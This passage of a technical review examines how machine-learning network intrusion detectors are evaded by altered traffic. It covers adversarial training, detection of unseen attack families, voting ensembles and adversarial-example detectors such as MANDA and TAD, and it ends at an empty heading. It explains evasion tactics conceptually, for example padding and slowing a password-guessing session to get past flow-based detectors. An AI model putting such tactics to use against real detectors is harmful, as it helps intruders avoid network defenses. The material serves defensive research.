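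For Neris and Virut, FENCE moved samples about four times as far as PGD did, though Dyrmishi and colleagues call the attacks similarly aggressive. The gap is partly because the researchers stopped PGD as soon as a sample evaded the detector, which left its samples just past the boundary. Protection near the boundary evidently extended further out in the same direction, perhaps because the network stopped treating a high byte count on that port as a sign of benign traffic.

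The test also favored PGD training because FENCE had to stay within distance 12, the same region that PGD searched during training. An intruder has no such limit. FENCE reached a 99% success rate against Chernikova and Oprea's undefended Neris detector only at distance 16, and Dyrmishi and colleagues did not test the hardened detectors at that distance.

Unrealistic and realistic samples do not always lie so close together. Chernikova and Oprea also attacked a detector of malicious internet domains with C&W, which ignores dependencies between features, and repaired the broken dependencies afterwards. Only 2 of 412 samples still evaded the detector. By contrast, Zaro's attacks remained nearly as effective when they recomputed dependent values after every step.

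Dyrmishi and colleagues found a similar mismatch outside network traffic. Training text classifiers on misspelled words protected them much less against synonym swaps than training on synonym swaps did. Training Windows malware detectors on unrealistic samples left their accuracy on realistic ones, meaning altered programs that still worked, at about 76%, while training on realistic samples raised it to 95%. The two kinds of sample had a cosine similarity of only 0.39, and using four times as many unrealistic samples didn't help. Dyrmishi cautions in a later summary, *From Testing to Defenses*, that the experiments used only one model architecture, training method and feature set per domain, so even the botnet result may not hold for a different detector.

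### Other ways of searching

FENCE, like PGD, follows the gradient of the detector's score. Training can make a network's gradients uninformative without making the network robust, and then every attack that relies on them fails. An attack that doesn't use gradients is therefore a more convincing test.

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) provide one in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, also on botnet traffic from CTU. Their attack first follows the gradient and repairs dependent features at every step. If that fails, it switches to a gradient-free genetic algorithm, which varies candidate samples and keeps the most promising ones. They ran the attack against five neural network architectures with and without PGD training. The table shows the percentage of botnet samples that each network still classified correctly.

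| Architecture | Ordinary training, unaltered | Ordinary training, attacked | PGD training, unaltered | PGD training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| RLN | 97.8 | 94.0 | 97.3 | 97.1 |
| VIME | 95.1 | 40.8 | 95.1 | 94.0 |
| STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.1 | 95.1 |
| TabNet | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The gradient step on its own did not fool any of the five ordinary networks. Testing only with gradients would have made all five look robust, including TabNet, which the genetic search defeated every time. PGD training made VIME robust to an attack that works differently and produces only valid feature vectors. The same training failed on TabNet, which then missed nearly all botnet samples even without an attack.

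These figures come from searches of 100 iterations. With 1,000 iterations, the accuracy of the ordinary RLN and VIME networks fell to zero, so a longer search might also lower the figures for the PGD-trained networks. The distance limit was only 0.5, which is not directly comparable with the limit of 12 in the FENCE experiments because the features may be scaled differently.

Results from other detectors are less encouraging. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) studied malware detectors that adapt as malware changes. Training against MalGuise, an attack based on tree search, gave no protection against PGD. Training against PGD did not consistently protect against MalGuise, and quadrupling the PGD budget did not reliably help. The researchers conclude that robustness depends on both the model and the threat. For network intrusion, adversarial training in *Robustness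 Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) cut the average attack success rate from 56% to 25%, but the gains varied by attack.

### Altered known attacks and new attacks

All of these tests start from known attacks. Operators also worry about zero-day attacks, which are new to the defender. Labeled examples of these are scarce, so some researchers have used altered versions of known attacks instead. Zaro originally planned to do the same, and to use a few unseen attack families to check that the altered attacks behaved like new ones. The altered attacks behaved differently from the unseen ones, and that mismatch became the subject of the study.

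Zaro compared two numbers for the same detectors on the corrected CIC-IDS2017 data, both at a 1% false-positive rate. The first is the detection rate for altered attacks from known families. The simulated attacker could change the 42 features that depend on its own traffic, at most roughly doubling a typical feature. The evasion methods included gradient methods that used a surrogate model, PGD with full knowledge of the neural networks, and searches that queried the detector's score, one of them designed for decision trees. Zaro used the lowest detection rate across these methods.

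The second number is the detection rate for a family missing from the training data. Zaro removed one of the six families, trained the detector on benign traffic and the other five, reset the threshold on benign traffic, and tested on the missing family. He repeated this for every family and averaged the results. The models were a random forest, XGBoost (which builds its trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones), a small convolutional network and a small transformer. The table gives averages over five runs with different random samples.

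| Model | Altered known attacks detected | Unseen families detected | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 76.2% | 23.5 |
| XGBoost | 99.7% | 40.2% | 59.5 |
| Convolutional network | 90.9% | 25.8% | 65.0 |
| Transformer | 94.6% | 22.8% | 71.8 |

The robustness score therefore overestimates how many new attacks a detector would catch by 24 to 72 points, and it did so in every run of every model. Mixtures of two known families, another common substitute for new attacks, were also too easy. The four models caught between 71% and 95% of them.

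The models also rank differently on the two measures. XGBoost was as robust as the random forest but caught about half as many flows from unseen families. The transformer was more robust than the convolutional network but slightly worse on unseen families. The only consistent result is that the tree models did better than the neural networks on both measures.

The averages hide large differences between families. The table leaves out the botnet and web attacks because their test sets had only 221 and 32 flows.

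| Unseen family | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service from one machine | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Denial of service from many machines | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Port scan | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0% | 2.3% |

Every model caught attacks from many machines when these were left out of training, probably because they resemble the single-machine attacks that were still in the training data. When the single-machine attacks were left out instead, the neural networks missed about 96% of them.

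How well the random forest detected unseen port scans also depended on which flows happened to be in the training sample. It caught more than 80% of the scans in two of the five runs and about 25% in the other three.

The robustness score weights every flow equally, and most flows come from denial-of-service attacks, while the score for unseen families weights every family equally. This difference could distort the comparison, so Zaro recalculated both scores using the same weighting. The gap was 23 to 66 points when each family counted equally, and 15 to 57 points when families were weighted by their number of flows, which favors the easily detected denial-of-service attacks.

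The features contain some information about new attacks, but too little to separate most of them from benign traffic at an acceptable number of false alarms. Zaro tested two anomaly detectors that learn only from benign traffic, so every attack family is new to them. They caught only 10.5% and 4.6% of the unseen attacks on average. Both had an AUC of about 0.9, so they usually scored attacks above benign traffic. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, an attack has to look stranger than 99% of benign flows, and many benign flows are odd too. XGBoost had the same problem with unseen port scans, catching only 10% of them despite an AUC of 0.949.

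Zaro also tried a version of the tree models that learns a separate class for each known family and raises an alarm when it is unsure that a flow is benign. This raised XGBoost's average on unseen families from 40.2% to 52.7% but lowered the random forest's from 76.2% to 67.0%.

On a corrected release of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the gap was 16.5 points for the random forest, 28.1 for XGBoost and 67.9 for the convolutional network. The result depends heavily on the data. When password guessing was an unseen attack family, XGBoost caught 4% of it in the 2017 traffic and all of it in the 2018 traffic.

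Zaro did not use adversarial training on any of his detectors, and he leaves open whether it would narrow the gap. There is little reason to expect much improvement, because adversarial training teaches a detector to recognize altered versions of known attacks, and the tree models already caught 99.7% of those while missing many new attacks.

### Using a robustness score

A robustness score is a detection rate for particular attacks, alterations, search methods and thresholds, and a defender can rely on it only for similar cases. Zaro's score of 99.7% for the random forest is evidence that it will usually catch an intruder who starts from a known attack and roughly doubles the packet sizes or delays on its own side. The score does not cover an intruder who also changes the server's replies.

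To find out whether adversarial training carries over to other attacks, a defender has to leave some attacks out of training and use them only for testing. A detector trained with gradient attacks should be tested against at least one attack that does not use gradients, at several distances. When a few realistic samples are available, Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest a preliminary check that takes less computation, which is to compare their direction with that of the unrealistic samples before generating thousands. From their text and malware experiments, they also conclude that if a small batch of unrealistic samples does not help, a larger one won't either.

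Testing whether robustness carries over to new attacks requires leaving some attack families out of training. This takes little compute. Zaro's main experiment, with five runs of four models in all settings, took 76 minutes on one graphics processor. Results should be reported at a fixed false-positive rate and separately for each run, since an average would hide differences like the random forest's on port scans, where it scored 25% in one run and 80% in another.

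How much each score matters depends on the mix of attacks the network faces. If a tenth of the malicious flows came from new families and the rest were altered versions of known attacks, Zaro's averages imply that the random forest would catch about 97% of all malicious flows and XGBoost about 94%. If half came from new families, the random forest would catch 88% and XGBoost 70%, although both models have the same robustness score.

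## Combining detectors that use different features

A defender who cannot make one detector resist every alteration can run several and combine their outputs. An intruder then needs traffic that gets past more than one model, which is much harder if the models miss different flows. Detectors that use the same features, however, often miss the same flows.

### Voting, averaging and stacking

In a vote, each detector decides separately whether to raise an alarm, and the defender sets how many alarms are needed, such as two of three for a majority. Averaging takes the mean of the detectors' scores and compares it with a threshold. If three detectors score a flow 0.45, 0.45 and 0.90 and every threshold is 0.5, a majority vote lets the flow through, but the average of 0.60 raises an alarm. With scores of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.05, a majority vote raises an alarm, but the average of 0.40 does not. An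 attacker who can push one detector's score close to zero therefore gains more against averaging than against voting.

Stacking trains a final model on the outputs of the combined detectors. This model can learn how much to rely on each detector only from its training traffic. If that traffic has no altered attacks, the model may rely mostly on the detector that is most accurate on unaltered flows, even if that detector uses the features that are easiest to change.

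Suppose each of three detectors misses 30% of the altered attacks and raises an alarm on 1% of benign flows. If their failures are independent, so that two detectors miss the same flow only by chance, the share that gets past a majority vote is

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.189 + 0.027 = 21.6%

The first term covers the flows that exactly two detectors miss, and the second covers those that all three miss. If the detectors all miss the same flows, the vote misses 30%, the same as one detector alone.

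| Alarms needed | Attacks missed, independent failures | Attacks missed, identical failures | Benign flows flagged, independent errors | Benign flows flagged, identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 2.7% | 30% | 2.97% | 1% |
| Two of three | 21.6% | 30% | 0.03% | 1% |
| Three of three | 65.7% | 30% | 0.0001% | 1% |

Requiring only one alarm gives the strongest protection against evasion, but it can nearly triple the false alarms.

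A majority vote can miss more attacks than its members do on average. If three detectors make 90 misses in total on 100 altered attacks, they average 30 each. But if every missed attack is missed by exactly two detectors, the majority misses 45. Voting also does worse when the members are weak. If each of the three misses 70% of the attacks independently, the majority misses 78%.

Zaro's results on unseen attack families show how this could happen in practice. The random forest caught nearly all the unseen denial-of-service flows from a single machine, while the convolutional network and the transformer caught about 4% each. A majority vote of the three would have caught at most about 8%, because a majority requires an alarm from at least one of the two networks.

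### Why members that share features fail together

Detectors trained on the same flow features all receive the same altered vector when an attacker changes the traffic. If the only training flows with long pauses and large packets are benign, any accurate model will learn to treat such flows as benign, whatever its algorithm. An attacker who slows down and pads a login attack then gets past all of them.

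A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each usually trained on a random selection of flows and features. Altered flow records still evaded the forests that Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues trained to detect botnets. Even giving each member different features may not be enough. Each of Kitsune's small neural networks receives a different group of features, but Han and colleagues evaded Kitsune. All of the groups describe the sizes, counts and timing of the same packets, so one delay or one extra packet can change many groups.

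How well combined detectors resist evasion depends on whether one change to the traffic can alter all their inputs at once. The four kinds of input below respond differently to changes in the password-guessing session.

| Input | What it records | Effect of padding | Effect of pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packet features | Sizes and gaps of recent packets | Sizes change | Gaps change |
| Flow features | Totals and averages for one connection | Sizes change | Duration and rates change |
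| Cross-connection features | Logins from one address in the past minute | None | Fewer logins, if the client makes one connection at a time |
| Host records | Failed logins in the server's own log | None | The same failures, spread over more time |

Suppose a flow detector treats sessions longer than 8 seconds as benign, and a second detector raises an alarm when an address opens more than five login connections in a minute. A password-guessing program opens one six-second connection after another and makes three guesses in each. Stretching the connections to 10 seconds gets past the flow detector, but the program still opens six a minute, which triggers the second detector. To evade both, it has to stretch them to 12 seconds, which cuts its speed from 30 guesses a minute to 15. The second detector therefore slows the attack but does not stop it. An attacker with many source addresses could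 avoid the slowdown, although the server's log would still show the failed logins.

RAIDS, a detector published in 2023, trains classifiers on several feature sets so that an attacker cannot guess which features it uses. It also passes the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, to a classifier. Part of this protection depends on secrecy, which helped only moderately in the Kitsune tests. An attacker who can observe the detector's verdicts does not need to know the feature sets.

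### One vote among three neural networks

The most detailed test of voting against altered traffic used detectors that all shared the same features. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms*, Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras trained three neural networks on 65 flow features from CSE-CIC-IDS2018: a fully connected network (MLP), a convolutional network (CNN), and a convolutional network with a recurrent part (C-LSTM).

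In this feature-space test, the simulated attacker knew nothing about the models but could send flows and learn whether the detector called each one benign or malicious. Five attack algorithms used this feedback to adjust feature vectors made from 50,000 malicious flows. They could change 22 features by up to 20% each.

Zhang and colleagues report success rates of up to 35.7% "by only altering time-based features". That description is too narrow, because six of the 22 features describe TCP window sizes or the bytes and packets in parts of a flow. Three of those six describe backward traffic. The attacks also relied heavily on these six features, changing the number of forward packets in a subflow by 11.5% on average but the gaps between forward packets by only about 2%.

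Zhang and colleagues then combined the three networks in a vote that labels a flow benign only if all three networks do, and ran the same attacks directly against it. The table gives success rates averaged over the five attacks, calculated from their results for each attack. In the first task the detector only has to separate malicious from benign flows, and in the second it also has to name the type of malicious traffic.

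| Detector | Malicious or benign | Type of attack |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 33.8% | 25.2% |
| CNN | 19.8% | 28.2% |
| C-LSTM | 27.2% | 14.0% |
| Vote of all three | 11.0% | 13.4% |

Zhang and colleagues report an average reduction of 17.12 percentage points for the first task, slightly more than these figures imply, and 9.02 for the second. Both reductions are relative to the average member, but a defender could run the best member instead. Compared with the best member, the vote gains about 9 points in the first task and less than 1 in the second.

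The three networks made mostly the same errors on unaltered traffic. Each missed between 4.6% and 4.8% of the malicious flows. If their errors had been independent, all three would have missed the same malicious flow about once in 10,000, but the vote still missed 4.6%. Voting raised false alarms only from about 32 to 36 per 1,000 malicious flows, whereas independent errors would have nearly tripled them. The shared errors kept the increase in false alarms small but also limited what the vote could add.

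Alterations made to evade one network often evaded another too. In the first task, 70% of the samples that evaded the CNN also evaded the MLP, though only 22% of those made for the MLP evaded the CNN. The vote stopped nearly all altered samples for most attack types, including the botnet. But about 55% of the infiltration flows evaded it under every attack algorithm, and these account for roughly half of the vote's remaining failures.

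The infiltration failures came from a feature missing from all three networks. Zhang and colleagues had removed three features that an attacker's changes might affect, including the total time between packets in the backward direction. When they restored that one, detection of infiltration rose above 97%. No way of combining the three networks' votes could have recovered the missing information, but an ensemble member with its own feature set might have.

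In the final tests, most of the successful attacks needed a single query, which means that the networks had already misclassified the original flow. The success rates count these flows as successes for the attacker, although they were not evasions.

### Training each member on attacks against the others

Zhang and colleagues also tried ensemble adversarial training. The training is called "ensemble" because each network trains on altered samples made against all three, so it sees alterations that work on other models as well as on itself. To make the samples, the researchers ran three gradient attacks with full knowledge of each network on 250,000 malicious flows, for both tasks. Of 4.5 million attempts, 3.45 million succeeded, and they added these samples to the training data. They did not require the samples to be valid traffic.

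The charts show that the success rate then fell by 6.70 and 5.78 percentage points, although the running text reads "drops to 6.70% and 5.78%". The second figure is for the task of separating malicious from benign flows. About 17% of attempts still succeeded in that task and 13% in the other, averaged over the three networks and the vote.

| Detector, malicious or benign | Before retraining | After retraining |
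|---|---|---|
| MLP | 33.8% | 22.9% |
| CNN | 19.8% | 13.8% |
| C-LSTM | 27.2% | 19.9% |
| Vote of all three | 11.0% | 12.0% |

Retraining helped each individual network but made their combined vote slightly worse, mostly because one attack, NES, succeeded about twice as often against the vote as before. Of the samples that had evaded each network before retraining, 40% to 53% still evaded it afterwards, compared with 82% of those that had evaded the vote. More training of the same kind does not seem to help against flows that fool all three networks at once.

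It also lowered the vote's precision on unaltered traffic from 0.964 to 0.943, which raised false alarms from about 36 to 58 per 1,000 malicious flows. With the dataset's mix of traffic, the share of benign flows that triggered false alarms rose from about 0.7% to 1.1%. This loss is not inevitable, since the same procedure raised the vote's precision from 0.963 to 0.984 on CIC-IDS2017.

The defenses reportedly restore detection to "nearly 100%" for most types of malicious traffic, but only with a third defense that blocks addresses sending many similar flows. With this defense added, the attacks' average success rate fell to about 5% against both the single networks and the vote, so voting contributed almost nothing further. Zhang and colleagues did not test the vote against an attacker with full knowledge of the three networks.

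### Where the gains come from in combined defenses

A researcher needs to test a single model and an ensemble, each with and without training on altered samples (adversarial training), to separate the effect of that training from the effect of combining models. *ELAT* compares all four versions, while most other studies leave out at least one. Its single models had an average F1 of 0.93 before the attacks and less than 0.3 under attack.

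In *A Defensive Framework Against Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Tafreshian and Zhang (2024) add several defenses one after another to a baseline that is already an ensemble. The ensemble consists either of traditional classifiers, such as logistic regression and random forests, or of neural networks. The paper reports a 35% increase in detection accuracy and a 12.5% reduction in false positives on average. The table gives recall on altered attacks after each addition.

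| Dataset and ensemble | Ensemble only | + Adversarial training and class balancing | + Feature engineering | + Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD, traditional | 0.050 | 0.644 | 0.759 | 0.910 |
| NSL-KDD, neural | 0.157 | 0.722 | 0.797 | 0.969 |
| UNSW-NB15, traditional | 0.064 | 0.512 | 0.611 | 0.987 |
| UNSW-NB15, neural | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.786 | 0.956 |

The undefended ensembles missed between 84% and 95% of the altered attacks, so combining different algorithms gave little protection by itself. Most of the gain came with the first step, but that step combines adversarial training with balancing, which adds synthetic examples of rare classes. Tuning then raised the traditional ensemble's recall on UNSW-NB15 from 0.611 to 0.987, an unusually large effect for adjusting a model's settings. Tafreshian and Zhang do not give the false-positive rates behind the 12.5%, although precision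 on unaltered traffic rose in all four cases.

A genetic algorithm produced the altered attacks by keeping the candidates that a stand-in ensemble of four traditional classifiers was most likely to classify as benign. The final recall of 0.91 to 0.99 therefore measures resistance to attacks transferred from another model. An attacker who ran the same search against the finished detector could evade it more often.

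*Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues, 2026) has a similar gap. It stacks seven classifiers, including a random forest, a nearest-neighbor classifier and a small neural network, using a logistic regression to combine them. An autoencoder trained on benign traffic then checks any flow the stack calls benign and raises an alarm if the reconstruction error is large. The researchers also trained the stack on altered samples. The reported detection rates show what each part added.

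| Version | NSL-KDD | UNSW-NB15 |
|---|---|---|
| Stack | 72.4% | 86.1% |
| Stack and autoencoder | 77.8% | 86.2% |
| Stack with adversarial training | 90.3% | 99.8% |
| All three | 93.0% | 99.97% |

Adversarial training added about 18 points on NSL-KDD and 14 on UNSW-NB15. The autoencoder added between 3 and 5 points on NSL-KDD and almost nothing on UNSW-NB15. The comparison includes no single classifier with adversarial training, so the stack's own contribution is unknown. The main comparisons also favor the full system, because the single classifiers trained only on unaltered traffic. Even so, the nearest-neighbor classifier alone had a higher F1 than the full system on UNSW-NB15, both on unaltered traffic (81.5% against 73.6%) and on all conditions together (82.9% against 78.6%).

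The near-perfect detection rate on UNSW-NB15 probably comes with many false alarms. Soltani and colleagues report 77.7% accuracy on the unaltered test set of 82,332 flows, which means about 18,000 errors. If the detector misses almost no attacks, nearly all of these errors are false alarms. The test set has only 37,000 benign flows, so about half of them would raise an alarm, assuming that the detection rate and accuracy describe the same detector. The autoencoder contributes to the false alarms because Soltani and colleagues set its threshold at the 95th percentile of reconstruction errors on validation traffic. If that traffic was benign, about 5% of benign flows would fail this check alone.

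Both attacks targeted models other than the finished stack. One followed the gradient of a separate neural network. The other trained a generator against another network and a vote of three simple classifiers, two of which were types also used in the stack.

The label "ensemble" can also describe a defense with only one detector. *Def-IDS*, by Wang, Pan and colleagues, trains one model on both the output of a generative network that imitates several classes of intrusion and altered samples from four known attacks, so an intruder still has only one detector to evade. *Ensemble Adversarial Training Based Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, by Haroon and Ali, does combine classifiers, and selects them by how well they withstand altered samples. This should exclude the weakest ones, but individually robust models can still fail on the same flows.

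### The cost of running more models

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Soltani and colleagues measured how much computation the extra models need. Three networks of similar size need about three times as much as one. A nearest-neighbor classifier can be slower still, because in its simplest form it compares every new flow with every stored training flow. UNSW-NB15 has 175,341 training flows, not counting any altered ones added later. Running the autoencoder only on flows that the stack calls benign saves little computation on an ordinary network, where nearly all flows are benign.

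Detectors that use packet, flow, cross-connection and host features need separate extraction and storage for each type, whereas detectors that share one feature vector can share the work of computing it. Host records also require software on the monitored machines. The sensor must match records of the same event before it can combine the verdicts. A flow record is complete only when the connection ends or times out, so a combined verdict that waits for it arrives later than a packet detector's alarm.

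## Detecting manipulated flows and probing

Every model in those ensembles classifies flows as benign or malicious, whereas an adversarial-example detector estimates whether someone has altered a flow to fool the main detector. It flags a flow that appears altered, even if the main detector classifies the flow as benign. The main detector's features and parameters stay the same, so a defender can add the adversarial-example detector to a system that is already running.

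This only works if manipulation leaves traces. Researchers have looked for them in four places:

- **Nearby training data.** Suppose the main detector calls a stretched login session benign, but most of the recorded flows closest to it are attacks. The conflict suggests that someone moved the session just far enough to change the verdict.
- **The decision boundary.** Many attack algorithms look for the smallest change that works, so their samples end up just past the boundary between malicious and benign. A little random noise then often flips the verdict back.
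- **Internal activations.** These are the outputs of a neural network's hidden layers. An altered flow may produce a pattern of activations that ordinary benign flows rarely produce, and a second model can learn to recognize it.
- **Reconstruction error.** An autoencoder trained on benign traffic reproduces unfamiliar flows badly. Soltani and colleagues added this check to their stack of classifiers.

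An attacker can avoid leaving some of these traces. If a flow is far past the boundary, its classification no longer changes when noise is added, and a flow that closely imitates benign traffic has benign neighbors and a low reconstruction error. Kitsune uses reconstruction error as its alarm score, and Han and colleagues lowered that score enough to evade it.

### MANDA: comparing a flow with its neighbors

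Wang, Chen and colleagues, in *MANDA*, combine the neighbor comparison with the noise test. The name stands for manifold and decision boundary. A manifold here is the region of feature space in which the flows of one class cluster. For each new flow *x*, MANDA works as follows:

1. A model of the training data estimates how likely *x* is to belong to the benign and the malicious cluster. It spreads labels from labeled flows to the flows around them, so that close neighbors and members of one cluster get the same label. The result is a pair of probabilities, *p*.
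2. The main detector produces its own pair of probabilities, *q*.
3. MANDA measures the disagreement: score₁ = ‖*p*‖ + ‖*q*‖ − ‖*p* + *q*‖.
4. It makes *N* copies of *x* with small random noise added, runs each through the main detector, and measures how much the outputs *p*ᵢ vary: score₂ = (average of ‖*p*ᵢ‖) − ‖average of *p*ᵢ‖.
5. A logistic regression, trained on the scores of clean and altered flows, turns the two scores into a decision.

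Both scores rely on the fact that vectors add up to their full combined length only when they point the same way. Suppose the neighbors of the stretched login session give it a 5% chance of being benign and a 95% chance of being malicious, while the main detector gives 90% and 10%. Then score₁ is 0.95 + 0.91 − 1.42 = 0.44. If the main detector had roughly agreed with the neighbors, giving 10% and 90%, score₁ would be almost 0. If noise completely flips the verdict in half of the copies, score₂ is 1 − 0.71 = 0.29, and if every copy gets the same output, it is 0.

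Wang and colleagues tested this on a small neural network that separates denial-of-service attacks from normal traffic in NSL-KDD. The attacker had full knowledge of the network and could change each modifiable feature by up to 5% of its range, but categories such as the protocol stayed fixed and correlated features had to change together. The network's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 64.3% under FGSM, 59.5% under BIM (a multi-step version of FGSM) and 42.7% under C&W. They then mixed the successful altered samples with an equal number of clean flows. The table gives the share of altered samples each method caught when it wrongly flagged 5%, then 15%, of the clean flows. Artifact is an older detector from image recognition.

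| Method | FGSM | BIM | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor comparison alone | 94.0% / 100% | 98.4% / 100% | 98.4% / 100% |
| Noise test alone | 17.3% / 53.6% | 27.9% / 98.6% | 71.0% / 97.9% |
| Both (MANDA) | 92.9% / 99.9% | 98.0% / 100% | 95.9% / 100% |
| Artifact | 12.6% / 96.6% | 14.8% / 96.3% | 28.1% / 97.7% |

At a 5% false-positive rate, the neighbor comparison had a higher detection rate alone than when combined with the noise test, under all three attacks. The paper's abstract gives MANDA's detection rate as 98.41%, but in the results that figure is for the neighbor comparison alone, under the BIM attack.

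Combining the neighbor comparison and the noise test did help on CIC-IDS2017, where the main detector also had to name the type of attack. When set to catch 95% of the altered samples, MANDA also flagged 6.7% of clean flows under FGSM, 7.0% under BIM and 2.5% under C&W. The neighbor comparison alone flagged 9.1%, 9.4% and 3.8%. The noise test alone flagged about 83% under FGSM and BIM, too many to be useful. Wang and colleagues explain that the classes lie at different distances from each other, so no single amount of noise suits every boundary.

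Flagging 5% of clean flows is a lot. For every 100,000 benign flows, it adds 5,000 flags to the main detector's own false alarms. The NSL-KDD tests also included benign flows altered to look malicious, which an evader has no reason to send, so the rates on that dataset do not describe evasion alone.

### What MANDA assumes about an altered attack

The neighbor comparison depends on Wang and colleagues' explicit assumption that an altered attack stays close to the malicious cluster, because it has to keep the essential properties of an attack. They reason that if it moved into the benign cluster, it would be a new benign sample and no longer an attack.

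That holds for images better than for traffic. A picture of a cat altered until it looks like a dog in every respect has become a picture of a dog. But a flow record contains only sizes, counts and timing, and the server checks a guessed password the same way whether the record looks like an attack or an employee logging in. Han and colleagues moved malicious traffic toward vectors that a surrogate model classified as benign, and their replayed attacks still worked. A flow altered that thoroughly might have mostly benign neighbors. The attacks against MANDA could rarely alter a flow that much, because they could change each feature by at most 5%.

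Wang and colleagues also ran what they call an adaptive attack. They made C&W push its samples further past the boundary, until the main detector's confidence in the wrong class exceeded its confidence in the right one by a set margin. As that margin grew from 10% to 80%, the AUC of MANDA's noise test fell from 0.932 to 0.895. The AUC of its neighbor comparison rose slightly, from 0.965 to 0.969, because a more confident wrong verdict conflicts more with the neighbors. An attacker who wanted to beat the neighbor comparison would instead search for flows with benign neighbors.

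Wang and colleagues also assume different attackers in the two versions of their paper. In the conference version, the attacker knows nothing about MANDA. In the journal version, the attacker can query MANDA, but the adaptive test doesn't use such queries.

### TAD: detectors that start from copies of the main one

Debicha, Bauwens and colleagues (2022), in *TAD*, train neural networks to tell altered flows from clean ones. They use transfer learning, which means that a new model starts from the parameters of one already trained on a related task. They compared three ways of doing this on NSL-KDD with samples altered by FGSM:

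- Keeping the main detector's layers fixed and training new layers on their activations gave a detection rate of 82% to 86%.
- Retraining the shared layers too raised it to 96% or 97%, but the main detector's F1 dropped by between 0.6 and 4.8%.
- Copying the layers and retraining the copy also gave about 97% and left the main detector unchanged. They chose this design.

The original network's activations therefore contain useful traces of manipulation, but a network that can adjust its own layers detects more of them.

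They then attached several such detectors to one intrusion detector. In one design, the main network had three hidden layers, and each adversarial-example detector started with copies of a different number of those layers. The three detectors produced nearly the same outputs, so combining them added little. In the other design, which resembles Kitsune, each group of correlated features had its own network (nine groups for NSL-KDD, five for CIC-IDS2017), and each adversarial-example detector monitored one group. Their outputs differed greatly, because an attack that changes only a few features leaves some groups untouched, and the detectors monitoring those groups did no better than chance.

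A majority vote works poorly here because most detectors may miss the alteration. Debicha and colleagues got their best results with the Dempster–Shafer rule, which combines degrees of belief and so gives more influence to a confident detector. In its simplest form, the rule multiplies the probabilities and rescales them. If two detectors give a flow a 40% chance of being altered and a third gives 99%, a majority vote classifies the flow as clean. Multiplying gives 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.99 = 0.158 for altered and 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.004 for clean, which rescales to about a 98% chance that the flow is altered.

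The table shows the combined detectors' accuracy on NSL-KDD, depending on which attack produced their training samples. The DeepFool attack estimates the nearest point on the decision boundary and moves the sample just past it. Half of the test samples were clean, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Attack in training | Tested on FGSM | Tested on PGD | Tested on C&W | Tested on DeepFool |
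|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.9% | 95.4% | 51.0% | 86.8% |
| PGD | 93.5% | 99.1% | 51.1% | 79.2% |
| C&W | 61.4% | 54.3% | 93.1% | 80.0% |
| DeepFool | 80.8% | 72.3% | 52.7% | 100% |
| All four | 98.2% | 99.8% | 88.9% | 99.7% |

Detectors trained on either FGSM or PGD, two closely related attacks, also recognized the other but did no better than chance on C&W. The reported averages of 81.85% on NSL-KDD and 88.67% on CIC-IDS2017 include tests on attacks that the detectors had trained on. Excluding those tests lowers the averages to about 72% and 83%. As with adversarial training, the problem is that the model learns the alterations its defender generated.

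These scores also combine missed manipulations with false flags. When trained on all four attacks, the detectors correctly classified 96% of a mixed test set in both datasets. Half of the set was clean, so they could have falsely flagged anywhere from 0% to 8% of clean flows.

Debicha and colleagues compared TAD with a simpler method that needs no dedicated detector. The simpler method runs each flow through two versions of the main network, one trained normally and one trained on altered samples, and flags the flow if their results differ. It was right 71.7% of the time on NSL-KDD and 74.1% on CIC-IDS2017. In all these tests, the attacker edited feature vectors and had full knowledge of the main detector but none of the added ones.

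### One small detector per feature

Four years later, Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, extended input splitting to single features in a defense for networks of connected devices. Their filter sits in front of the intrusion detector and has 13 sub-detectors, each of which estimates from one feature whether the flow is altered. The filter combines these estimates, weighting each by the sub-detector's recall on separate data.

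The test attack changed only a flow's duration, forward packets and forward bytes, along with the totals and rates that depend on them. The attacker trained substitute models on a separate half of the data and never queried the real detector. The table gives the share of altered flows that each type of intrusion detector caught, averaged over four substitute models.

| Intrusion detector | No filter | Filter, Bayesian averaging | Filter, Dempster–Shafer |
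|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbor | 49% | 68% | 68% |
| Random forest | 53% | 67% | 70% |
| Decision tree | 52% | 60% | 63% |
| XGBoost | 64% | 70% | 74% |

The filter with the Dempster–Shafer rule caught 10 to 19 percentage points more on average, but between 26% and 37% of the altered flows still got through. The filter was trained on samples from the same attack, which is the easiest case for it. Compared with an ordinary adversarial-example detector that receives all the features, it did clearly better only for the decision tree.

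Part of the reason may be that a sub-detector with one feature cannot check whether features fit together. A 12-second login session is ordinary, and so is one with 2,100 forward bytes, but the combination might be unusual. The attack also leaves five of the 13 features unchanged, including the ports and the backward packet count, so their sub-detectors can learn at most which kinds of flow tend to be altered.

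The weighting is also flawed because recall does not count false flags, so a sub-detector that called every flow altered would have perfect recall and get the largest weight. In one of the 16 combinations of detector and substitute model, adding the filter with Bayesian averaging lowered the detection rate from 50% to 39%. A filter that only removes suspicious flows cannot make the detector behind it miss more attacks, so either the test samples differed or the filter sometimes overrode correct alarms.

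### A third class for altered attacks

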